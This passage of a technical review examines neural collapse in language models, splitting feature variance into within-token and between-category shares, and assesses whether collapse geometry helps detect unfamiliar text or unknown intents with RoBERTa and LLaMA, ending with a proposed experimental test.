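If all the centred vectors have the same length $r$, the first sum is $Kr^2$. The second has $K(K-1)$ terms, each equal to $r^2$ times a cosine. The average cosine must therefore be

$$\overline{\cos} = -\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

This is the cosine between any two vectors of a simplex ETF, but the proof does not assume equal angles. For example, suppose two classes lie at $(1, 0)$ and two at $(-1, 0)$. Two of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and four have a cosine of −1, so the average is $-1/3$, as in a simplex of four classes. Yet each class coincides with another, so the arrangement is far from a simplex.

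An earlier version of Abrahao's paper made the same mistake. It grouped tokens into ten categories, found an average cosine of about −0.10 between their centred means, and took the closeness to $-1/9$ as a sign of a simplex. Random groupings of the same tokens gave averages just as close to $-1/9$.

The identity also affects one of Wu and Papyan's results. They report that the average cosine between centred class means falls in larger models until it levels off at about 0.001. If all 29,233 centred class means had the same length, the average would be −0.00003 whatever the angles between them, so the difference must come from unequal lengths. The variation of the cosines measures how unequal the angles are, and Wu and Papyan found that it grew with model size.

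### Three levels of variance

Instead of asking how close a language model is to collapse, Abrahao measured where its features vary. Group the tokens into categories, and the total variance splits exactly into three parts:

$$\sum_c n_c \sigma_c^2 \;+\; \sum_c n_c \|\mu_c - m_{k(c)}\|_2^2 \;+\; \sum_k N_k \|m_k - \mu_G\|_2^2.$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of times token $c$ occurs as the next token, $m_k$ is the mean feature of category $k$, $k(c)$ is the category of token $c$, and $N_k$ is the number of occurrences in category $k$. The first part is the spread among contexts that precede the same token, the second is the difference between tokens in the same category, such as "cat" and "dog", and the third is the difference between categories. Dividing each part by the total gives a share that doesn't depend on the scale of the features.

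Suppose each feature vector has one entry. The means of "cat" and "dog" are 4 and 6, and those of "ran" and "sat" are −4 and −6. All four tokens are equally common, and the variance within each token is 74. The category means are 5 and −5, so the total variance is made up of 74 within tokens, 1 between tokens in the same category, and 25 between categories. Under exact NC1, the variance within tokens would be zero.

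Abrahao measured 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families on Wikipedia text, using the roughly 500 most frequent tokens and ten categories found by clustering the token means. The table gives the shares as percentages for seven of the models.

| Model | Context within a token | Tokens within a category | Between categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 82.5 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
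| Pythia-1B | 91.4 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 78.8 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8 | 3.6 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7 | 7.9 | 7.4 |

In every model except GPT-2 XL, differences in context between occurrences of the same token account for 79% to 91% of the variance, and differences between broad categories account for 4% to 12%. GPT-2 XL's category means lie almost on a line. Across the other 13 models, the shares show no consistent trend with size, although the largest model has about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. The shares also changed little when Abrahao repeated the measurement on eight of the models, using at least 24,000 tokens.

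The measurements come from the layer before the last, but neural collapse concerns the feature that enters the output matrix, so the final layer might be somewhat more collapsed. The shares also weight tokens by how often they occur, so very common words such as "the" affect them heavily.

### Why some spread has to remain

Abrahao argues that the spread stores information the model needs. An alternative explanation for these numbers is that language models would collapse if they trained for longer.

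Suppose a category contains only "cat" and "dog". If every feature in that category lay at one point, the model would give the same odds of "cat" against "dog" in every context. To use the context, it has to give different contexts different features. Let $q$ be the probability of "cat" given that the next token is one of the two, and $\bar{q}$ its average over contexts. The information $I$ that the context provides about the choice is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\bar{q}$ to $q$, which is zero if the context never changes the odds. If the weight vectors of the two tokens differ by a vector $u$ of length at most $R$, and $D$ is the average squared distance of the category's features from their mean, Abrahao proves that

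$$D \geq \frac{16\,\bar{q}(1 - \bar{q})}{R^2}\, I.$$

The proof has three steps:

1. The divergence is at most $(q - \bar{q})^2 / (\bar{q}(1 - \bar{q}))$, so the variance of $q$ is at least $\bar{q}(1 - \bar{q})\,I$.
2. The probability $q$ is a logistic function of $u \cdot h$, and the slope of that function never exceeds $1/4$. The variance of $u \cdot h$ is therefore at least 16 times that of $q$.
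3. The variance of $u \cdot h$ is at most $R^2 D$.

For example, suppose half of the contexts make "cat" 90% likely and the other half make it 10% likely. Then $\bar{q} = 0.5$ and $I = 0.37$, so with $R = 1$ the features need a $D$ of at least 1.47. The actual minimum is 4.83, because the logits must differ by 2.2 in one direction or the other.

This proof covers categories of exactly two tokens. For larger categories, Abrahao only conjectures a similar bound, and expects it to be very weak. With about 500 tokens in a category, the constant would be at least 10,000 times smaller.

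The floor limits collapse within a category, but it does not by itself rule out ordinary neural collapse, in which each token is its own class. If all "cat" contexts shared one point and all "dog" contexts another, $D$ could be large while the spread within each token was zero. Ambiguous text prevents this. In the example above, "cat" follows 90% of the contexts at one point but also 10% of those at the other, so a model with the right probabilities has some spread within each token. This spread makes up 36% of the variance in this category. If "cat" were 60% likely at one point and 40% likely at the other, the share would be 96%. We should therefore expect even an ideal model to have a large spread within tokens when the next token is hard to predict.

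### How well the measurements fit the floor

Abrahao also found that token means within a category differed more when the context provided more information about which token comes next. The rank correlation was positive in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of grouping the tokens, ranging from 0.39 to 0.85. The link remained when Abrahao estimated the information from word counts instead of the model's own probabilities. Information estimated from one model also predicted how much the means differed in another.

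However, these differences between tokens are the middle part of the variance and make up only 4% to 13% of it. The total spread within a category showed no consistent link with the information, even though the floor applies to the total. Abrahao explains this by proposing that the rest of the spread stores context for other predictions. That is plausible, but the correlations don't show that most of the 79% to 91% is useful information.

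A more direct test measured the variance of the difference between two tokens' logits, the quantity in the second step of the proof. This variance exceeded its floor for all 286 pairs of tokens. Since the inequality is a theorem, this mainly confirms that the measurements are sound. The median variance was 21 times the floor, so the inequality allows much tighter features than these models have.

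### Whether the two papers conflict

Wu and Papyan report movement towards collapse, while Abrahao's title calls collapse forbidden. Much of this disagreement arises because Wu and Papyan measure the direction of change and Abrahao measures how much spread remains. Features can become more evenly arranged while most of their variance still lies within tokens. Wu and Papyan themselves considered full collapse very unlikely.

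Wu and Papyan found that larger models have tighter classes, using the measure that depends on scale, but Abrahao found no consistent trend using shares that don't. Wu and Papyan also trained small models on simple stories for up to ten epochs, while Abrahao used published models trained on much broader text. Recomputing Wu and Papyan's results without the extra factor would help settle the disagreement.

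They also differ on the effect of longer training. Abrahao followed published checkpoints of the Pythia models. The share of variance between categories rose to between 15% and 21% within about the first 512 steps, then fell to about 6%. In four of six model sizes, it later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. The share within tokens moved roughly the opposite way, falling to between 66% and 68% and then rising back above 83%, while the models' predictions kept improving. In the artificial languages of Zhao and colleagues, however, categories faded as training continued. Those models trained on the same few sequences thousands of times, so they could reach a final phase that ordinary language models never enter.

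The newest model in these measurements is OLMo-2-1B, from 2025. Its category share peaked at 20% after about 1 billion tokens of training, fell to 8% at 21 billion, and was 11% at 4 trillion. Abrahao set four criteria before this test, and the model met three. Neither paper covers models trained to follow instructions, and the largest model tested has 6.9 billion parameters, so the geometry of today's leading systems is unknown.

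### No free direction for outliers

Even if a language model collapsed as far as its dimensions allow, its output matrix $W$ could still prevent the separation loss from reaching zero for outliers with nonzero features. An outlier with feature $h$ has zero loss only if $Wh = 0$. In GPT-2 small, $W$ has 50,257 rows and 768 columns. If 768 of those rows are linearly independent, $W$ has full rank and the only solution is $h = 0$.

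The smallest possible loss depends on how evenly the weight vectors cover the space. A cosine is never larger than 1 in absolute value, so its absolute value is at least its square. For a feature $z$ of unit length,

$$L_{\text{Sep}}(z) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c |z \cdot \hat{w}_c| \;\geq\; z^\top M z \;\geq\; \lambda_{\min}(M), \qquad M = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \hat{w}_c \hat{w}_c^\top.$$

The smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}(M)$ is positive exactly when $W$ has full rank, assuming that no weight vector is zero.

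If the weight vectors spread evenly in all directions, the loss is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, or 0.029 for 768 dimensions, wherever the feature points, so it is almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar text. A feature that points exactly along one token's weight vector adds only about $1/50{,}257$ to the average. Rotating an outlier's feature during training would therefore barely lower the loss. The CIFAR-100 network with 64 feature dimensions had a milder form of this problem.

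Full rank rules out a loss of exactly zero, but not a loss close to it. If the weight vectors hardly extend in some direction, outliers could still move there. Theory doesn't settle how likely this is. Alcala and colleagues proved that the lowest-loss softmax codes among those they studied always span the whole feature space. But *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) showed that depth alone can favour arrangements with fewer dimensions in deep linear networks, even when there is room for a simplex. Both results concern models far simpler than a language model. Computing the singular values of $W$ would settle the question for a particular model.

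Outlier exposure has a similar difficulty. All tokens have equal probabilities only if their logits are equal, so $h$ must be orthogonal to every difference between two weight vectors. If those differences also span all 768 dimensions, only $h = 0$ gives exactly uniform probabilities. GPT-2 normalises $h$ just before the output matrix, which generally keeps it away from zero.

Separating outliers from broad categories instead of individual tokens probably wouldn't work in GPT-2 small. Ten centred category means span at most nine of its 768 dimensions, which leaves at least 759, but differences between categories make up only about 4% of the variance. Unless the rest happens to be concentrated in the same nine dimensions, ordinary text would also lie mostly outside the category subspace, so a feature outside it wouldn't indicate unfamiliar text. A text classifier with a few labels is more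 promising, because it has far fewer weight vectors than dimensions and its training doesn't require it to distinguish thousands of possible next words.

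## Detecting unfamiliar text with collapse geometry

Like an image classifier, a banking assistant that sorts messages into a few dozen kinds of request has fixed labels and many more feature dimensions than labels, and some customers will ask for something that no label covers. Collapse geometry is more likely to help here than in next-token prediction, where the output matrix probably leaves no free direction for outliers. However, no published work appears to test NECO, NCI or the separation loss on unfamiliar text, or to measure NC1 to NC3 in a text classifier alongside its detection performance. *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) studies collapse in language models, but for fairness. The available evidence comes from experiments on related questions.

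### What counts as unfamiliar text

An unknown intent is a request that fits none of a classifier's labels, such as a request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system. Detecting unknown intents is the same task as out-of-distribution detection for images, applied to text.

Text on a new topic or from a new domain is different, because the labels may still apply. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, distinguish semantic features, which depend on the label, from background features, which don't. In a film review, "beautifully" is semantic and "movie" is background. They trained RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification, to label short film reviews as positive or negative. It correctly classified 93.8% of new film reviews and 94.4% of Yelp business reviews. A detector that rejected the Yelp reviews would mostly discard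 correct answers. Text from a new domain matches the image task only if it also lacks a valid label, as when a topic classifier receives a photo caption.

Unusual prompts are even harder to define for a general model, because it has no fixed labels and its training data are vast and often undisclosed. The survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) considers a general definition very difficult, if not impossible, but a definition for one application more feasible. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) accordingly counts text as OOD if it differs from a chosen reference set, even if the model saw similar text in pretraining.

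These distinctions affect which scores can work. Write $\phi_s$ for the semantic features of an input $x$ and $\phi_b$ for its background features. If the background is independent of both the label $y$ and the semantic features, then

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_b)\,p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y).$$

The background cancels out of the class probabilities, so even a perfect classifier's probabilities contain no information about it. Training for classification also pushes the features to discard background information, which suggests that collapse-based scores should detect unknown intents better than new domains.

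Arora and colleagues found this pattern in simpler scores. They compared RoBERTa's maximum softmax probability with the perplexity of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the ID data. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For detecting news stories from unseen sections, softmax probability had an AUROC of 78.9% and perplexity had 60.2%. For distinguishing Yelp reviews from film reviews, softmax probability had 57.5% and perplexity had 98.7%. Perplexity did better on 11 of 12 pairs of datasets with a background shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) also found detectors that did worse than chance on Yelp reviews, possibly because the longer reviews contain more clues and make the classifier more confident.

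### How fine-tuning changes detection

In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) come closest to measuring collapse in text classifiers. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base for ten epochs and tracked detection performance and two angles in its features. The angle between a feature and its class mean is a rough counterpart of NC1, and the average angle between class means is a rough counterpart of NC2. They don't discuss neural collapse, but the setting is favourable to it. RoBERTa-base has 768 feature dimensions, so full collapse with 20 classes would leave 749 of them empty.

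The table shows three of their experiments with cross-entropy loss. The first uses discussion posts on 20 topics as ID data and RTE, a set of sentence pairs for testing logical inference, as OOD data. The second uses full-length film reviews from IMDB and single sentences from film reviews in SST-2. The third divides the sections of one news site into known and unknown classes.

| ID and OOD data | Training | Angle to class mean | Angle between class means | FPR95, Mahalanobis | FPR95, nearest neighbours |
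| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discussion posts, RTE | None | 4.3° | 1.5° | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 1 epoch | 24.3° | 89.8° | 22.1 | 33.2 |
| | 10 epochs | 14.3° | 92.2° | 28.5 | 41.0 |
| Film reviews, SST-2 | None | 6.1° | 0.6° | 0.4 | 21.0 |
| | 1 epoch | 21.8° | 87.0° | 25.4 | 43.2 |
| | 10 epochs | 14.3° | 130.3° | 61.8 | 74.1 |
| News, unseen sections | None | 9.2° | 3.1° | 93.9 | 84.5 |
| | 1 epoch | 38.3° | 86.4° | 62.6 | 48.1 |
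| | 10 epochs | 23.6° | 92.0° | 47.9 | 48.9 |

Fine-tuning made it harder to detect text from new domains but easier to detect text from new classes. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa maps a whole dataset into one narrow cone, where the classes overlap, and text from another domain falls outside it. Fine-tuning splits the cone into class clusters, and text from a new domain then often falls between them. Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off in images when they fine-tuned DINOv2.

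The table doesn't show that tighter collapse causes the harm. On the discussion posts, most of the harm came in the first epoch, when the classes separated. Over the next nine epochs the clusters tightened considerably, but FPR95 with the Mahalanobis distance rose by only 6.4 points.

The film reviews provide stronger evidence against tight clusters, since FPR95 rose by 36.4 points after the first epoch while classification accuracy stayed at about 94%. With supervised contrastive training, the features ended 4.2° from their class means, and the two means were 168° apart, close to the 180° of a two-class simplex. FPR95 rose from 38.1% after one epoch to 80.0% in that run. But SST-2 sentences are also positive or negative film reviews, so it may be correct for a classifier to place them in its existing clusters.

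Both angles are imperfect measures of collapse. The average of 92.2° is close to the 93° angles of a 20-class simplex. However, Uppaal and colleagues must have measured angles without subtracting the global mean, since the average before fine-tuning could not otherwise have been 1.5°. An average near 93° therefore shows that the directions of the class means nearly cancel, but the individual angles could still vary widely.

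They also took most of their features from before the dense layer in RoBERTa's classification head, whereas neural collapse concerns the features after it, which enter the last linear layer. For the discussion posts, detection was worse with these later features. FPR95 with the Mahalanobis distance, averaged over seven OOD datasets, was 19.2% before the dense layer and 27.0% after it. For the unseen news sections, FPR95 hardly changed. A collapse detector would therefore have to use the features that were less useful for finding new domains.

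A system could keep the original features and train only a classifier on top, but this lowers accuracy. On the discussion posts, this approach reached 61% after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning. Running an unmodified copy of RoBERTa beside the fine-tuned classifier would avoid that loss but require extra computation.

The perfect scores before fine-tuning may partly reflect text length, since discussion posts are usually much longer than the sentences in SST-2 or RTE. Uppaal and colleagues did not control for length. In Saghir's tests, one score detected spam messages with an AUROC of 91.9%, but only 53.0% when the messages compared were of similar length. Matching by length also changed which messages remained in the test, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of length.

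### Large language models as detectors

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with LLaMA, a family of general language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They represented each text by the feature of its last token. They tested sentiment data against other datasets, and some banking or travel requests against requests with withheld intents from the same domain. The table gives FPR95 with the Mahalanobis distance.

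| ID data | OOD data | 7B, original | 7B, fine-tuned | 65B, original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 film reviews | Other datasets | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Banking requests | Unseen banking intents | 56.8 | 23.1 | 25.5 |
| Travel requests | Unseen travel intents | 68.0 | 4.5 | 18.2 |

Fine-tuning again helped with unseen intents, but this time it did almost no harm on new domains. Liu, Zhan and colleagues attribute this to training the model to write the label as text, such as "positive", instead of attaching a new classifier. When they attached a classifier, detection was worse with every score they tried.

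One possible reason is that the fine-tuning method, LoRA, leaves the output matrix fixed. It adds small trainable matrices inside the network and doesn't change the original weights. The weight vectors for "positive" and "negative" therefore stay where pretraining put them and cannot rotate into a simplex ETF, whereas those of a newly attached classifier can. Writing labels as text may protect detection by limiting collapse, but nobody has measured collapse in the two versions.

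When the few-example tests use one training example per class, NC1 holds exactly but artificially, because each example is its own class mean and the within-class covariance is zero. The Mahalanobis distance requires the inverse of that covariance, and its AUROC was exactly 50% on all four ID datasets. Cosine distance still achieved 90.5% to 99.1%.

Liu, Zhan and colleagues attribute the success of cosine distance to LLaMA's features being spread in all directions, whereas RoBERTa's lie in a narrow cone. The average cosine between two sentences was 0.47 to 0.55 in LLaMA-7B and 0.999 in RoBERTa-large. But their results show that a wide spread isn't necessary, since cosine distance on the original RoBERTa-large distinguished discussion posts from other datasets with an AUROC of 99.8%. LLaMA's features aren't evenly spread either. An average cosine of 0.47 means that, after scaling to unit length,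 the features have a mean of length $\sqrt{0.47}$, or about 0.69. Anyone designing a detector that compares angles in such a space has to decide how to handle this large shared component.

### Detectors for unknown intents

Work on unknown intents has produced methods that resemble collapse detectors without relying on the theory. *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary* (2020) learns a radius $\Delta_k$ around the mean $c_k$ of each known intent. It rejects a message with feature $z$ if

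$$\|z - c_k\|_2 > \Delta_k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

and otherwise chooses the nearest mean. This is the decision rule of NC4 with an option to reject. It works best when the clusters are compact and unknown intents land between them.

Detecting unfamiliar messages may not require a separate cluster for each known intent. In *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*, Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) treat all known messages as a single class, find several clusters in the features of a small sentence encoder, and learn boundaries around them. They chose this design because detectors that also have to separate the known intents get less accurate as the number of intents grows. They report better detection than their baselines on three intent datasets.

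*DROID* (2025) uses outliers in training, as the separation loss does. On banking requests, with 100 outliers from other domains and 100 synthetic ones, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for unknown intents was about 94% when a quarter of the intents were known and 86% to 88% when three quarters were. Part of this fall occurs because F1 tends to drop when unknown messages make up a smaller share of the test. None of these methods measures collapse or penalises the cosine with class weight vectors, so we can't infer from their success whether the separation loss would work on text.

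### NCI applied to wrong answers

One study has applied a collapse-inspired detector to a general language model, but to find wrong answers rather than unfamiliar text. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), who include both creators of NCI, computed NCI's angle score for every token a model generated and averaged the scores over the answer. They left out NCI's term for feature length.

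NCI needs the mean training feature, which nobody can easily compute for a language model. They replaced it with the point at which the logits vary least across the vocabulary. In Llama-3.2-3B the output layer has no biases, so this point is the origin, and the score for predicted token $c$ becomes

$$\cos(w_c, h)\,\|w_c\|_2 = \frac{w_c \cdot h}{\|h\|_2}.$$

With the origin in place of the mean feature, NCI is the maximum logit divided by the length of the feature. On common-sense questions, this score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 66.07%, compared with 63.23% for perplexity. When Liu and Qin instead subtracted a mean estimated from the dataset's training questions, AUROC fell to 62.79%. They had derived NCI from the alignment between weight vectors and centred features, so the better result without an estimated mean gives little support to that theory. The questions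 may have been a poor sample of the model's training data, but the origin is also an odd substitute for the mean if other models' features have a shared component as large as LLaMA-7B's.

NCI still beat perplexity by 1.6 to 9.7 points of AUROC across two models and three reasoning datasets. However, a score that is based on the distance to decision boundaries and doesn't depend on collapse beat NCI in all six cases after its creators tuned the number of alternative tokens.

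Finding wrong answers also differs from detecting unfamiliar text, because a model can make an arithmetic mistake on an ordinary question or correctly answer one unlike anything in its training data. These results show that the angle between a feature and a weight vector reflects a language model's confidence, but they don't establish whether it reflects unfamiliarity.

### A distant average with nearby members

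NC5 describes the average OOD feature, but an earlier example showed that individual outliers can behave quite differently. Saghir found a similar difference between average and individual behavior in real text. The experiments used nine measurements of how Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, transforms a text from layer to layer. The detector fitted a mean and covariance to the measurements from ordinary messages, then flagged messages whose measurements were far from that mean.

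On hate speech, with lengths matched, this distance had an AUROC of 44.4%, so hateful messages tended to look more typical than ordinary ones. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 64.4% from the same nine measurements, so they did contain useful information. The centre of the hateful messages was further from the reference than the centre of the ordinary ones, but the hateful messages were so much less spread out that their mean squared distance from the reference was smaller. In a one-dimensional example with the reference at 0, ordinary messages at −3 and 3 have a mean of 0 and hateful messages at 1 and 2 have a mean of 1.5, but both hateful messages are closer to 0 than either ordinary one.

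To test this explanation, Saghir spread out the hateful messages' features around their mean until their spread matched that of the ordinary messages. AUROC rose from 44.4% to 54.5%. On spam, where the OOD messages had the wider spread, matching the spreads reduced AUROC from 74.2% to 63.6%.

The reversal also appeared with toxic comments and ironic tweets, but of ten other evaluations, five were above chance and five were inconclusive. The measurements also differ from the features NECO or NCI would use. Still, a test of NC5 on text should report individual messages' scores, because a distant or orthogonal mean would not guarantee a correct ranking.

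### Substitutes for class means

A general model has no class means, so a collapse detector would need other reference points. Familiar text, including text not used to choose these points, would have to lie close to them relative to the distances between them. The points would also have to span a subspace that contains most of the variation in familiar text without filling the whole space. Unfamiliar texts would have to fall outside that subspace or far from every point, individually as well as on average.

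Contexts grouped by next token fail the first requirement in the models Abrahao measured, because most of the variance is between contexts that share the same next token.

Task labels are more promising where an operator can list what a system is for. The operator could average the features of example prompts for each supported task, such as translation or summarising. The original LLaMA models already separate whole datasets well, which is encouraging, although datasets also differ in format and length. But pretraining includes no loss that pulls all translation prompts towards one point, so their spread could be large. A familiar prompt that asks for both a translation and a summary might also fall between the two task means.

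Hidden states can be clustered without labels, but a clustering algorithm will return clusters even from a single cloud of points. The clusters should therefore reappear in held-out familiar text and when the algorithm starts from a different random seed. Using more clusters can make each one tighter, but $K$ cluster means can span up to $K - 1$ dimensions around their global mean, so a fine enough clustering would leave no directions outside that span, which a subspace detector needs.

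All these substitutes require someone to choose a reference set of familiar text. A detector built on them can identify text unlike that set, which is often what an operator wants, but it can't determine whether the model's training data included similar text.

### A decisive test

A direct test should start with fixed labels, where the theory is most likely to hold. It could use CLINC150, a dataset of short requests with 150 intents. Withholding 50 intents would leave 100 classes, which would occupy 99 of RoBERTa-base's 768 dimensions under full collapse. The withheld intents would serve as near outliers, and requests from unrelated datasets, matched for length, would serve as far outliers. A separate set should express known intents in a different style, since the detector should accept these requests.

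The researchers would save the classifier before fine-tuning, after one epoch, when training error reaches zero, and long afterwards. They would repeat the run with several random seeds. At each checkpoint, they would use the features that enter the last linear layer to measure NC1, NC3 and the variation in angles between centred class means, for both training messages and new ones.

They would then compare NECO and NCI with the maximum softmax probability, energy, nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis distance. Unlike Ben Ammar and colleagues, they would choose all settings without the test outliers. The distance-based scores should also run on the original features, since those did so well on new domains. The comparison should also include perplexity and the likelihood ratio that *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) obtains from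 a fine-tuned model. To test the separation loss, the researchers would continue training from the same checkpoints using outlier exposure, with and without that loss. The auxiliary text would come from a source that doesn't appear in the tests.

The most informative comparison would be between the collapse detectors and the Mahalanobis distance. If NECO or NCI improved relative to the Mahalanobis distance as collapse tightened, while classification accuracy stayed constant, that would be good evidence that the geometry itself helps. If every score improved together, better features in general would be enough to explain it. Training time would change along with collapse, so the test should also vary collapse at a fixed number of epochs. This could be done by training with both Adam and AdamW, which Zhao and colleagues found to produce very different degrees of NC3 in image classifiers.
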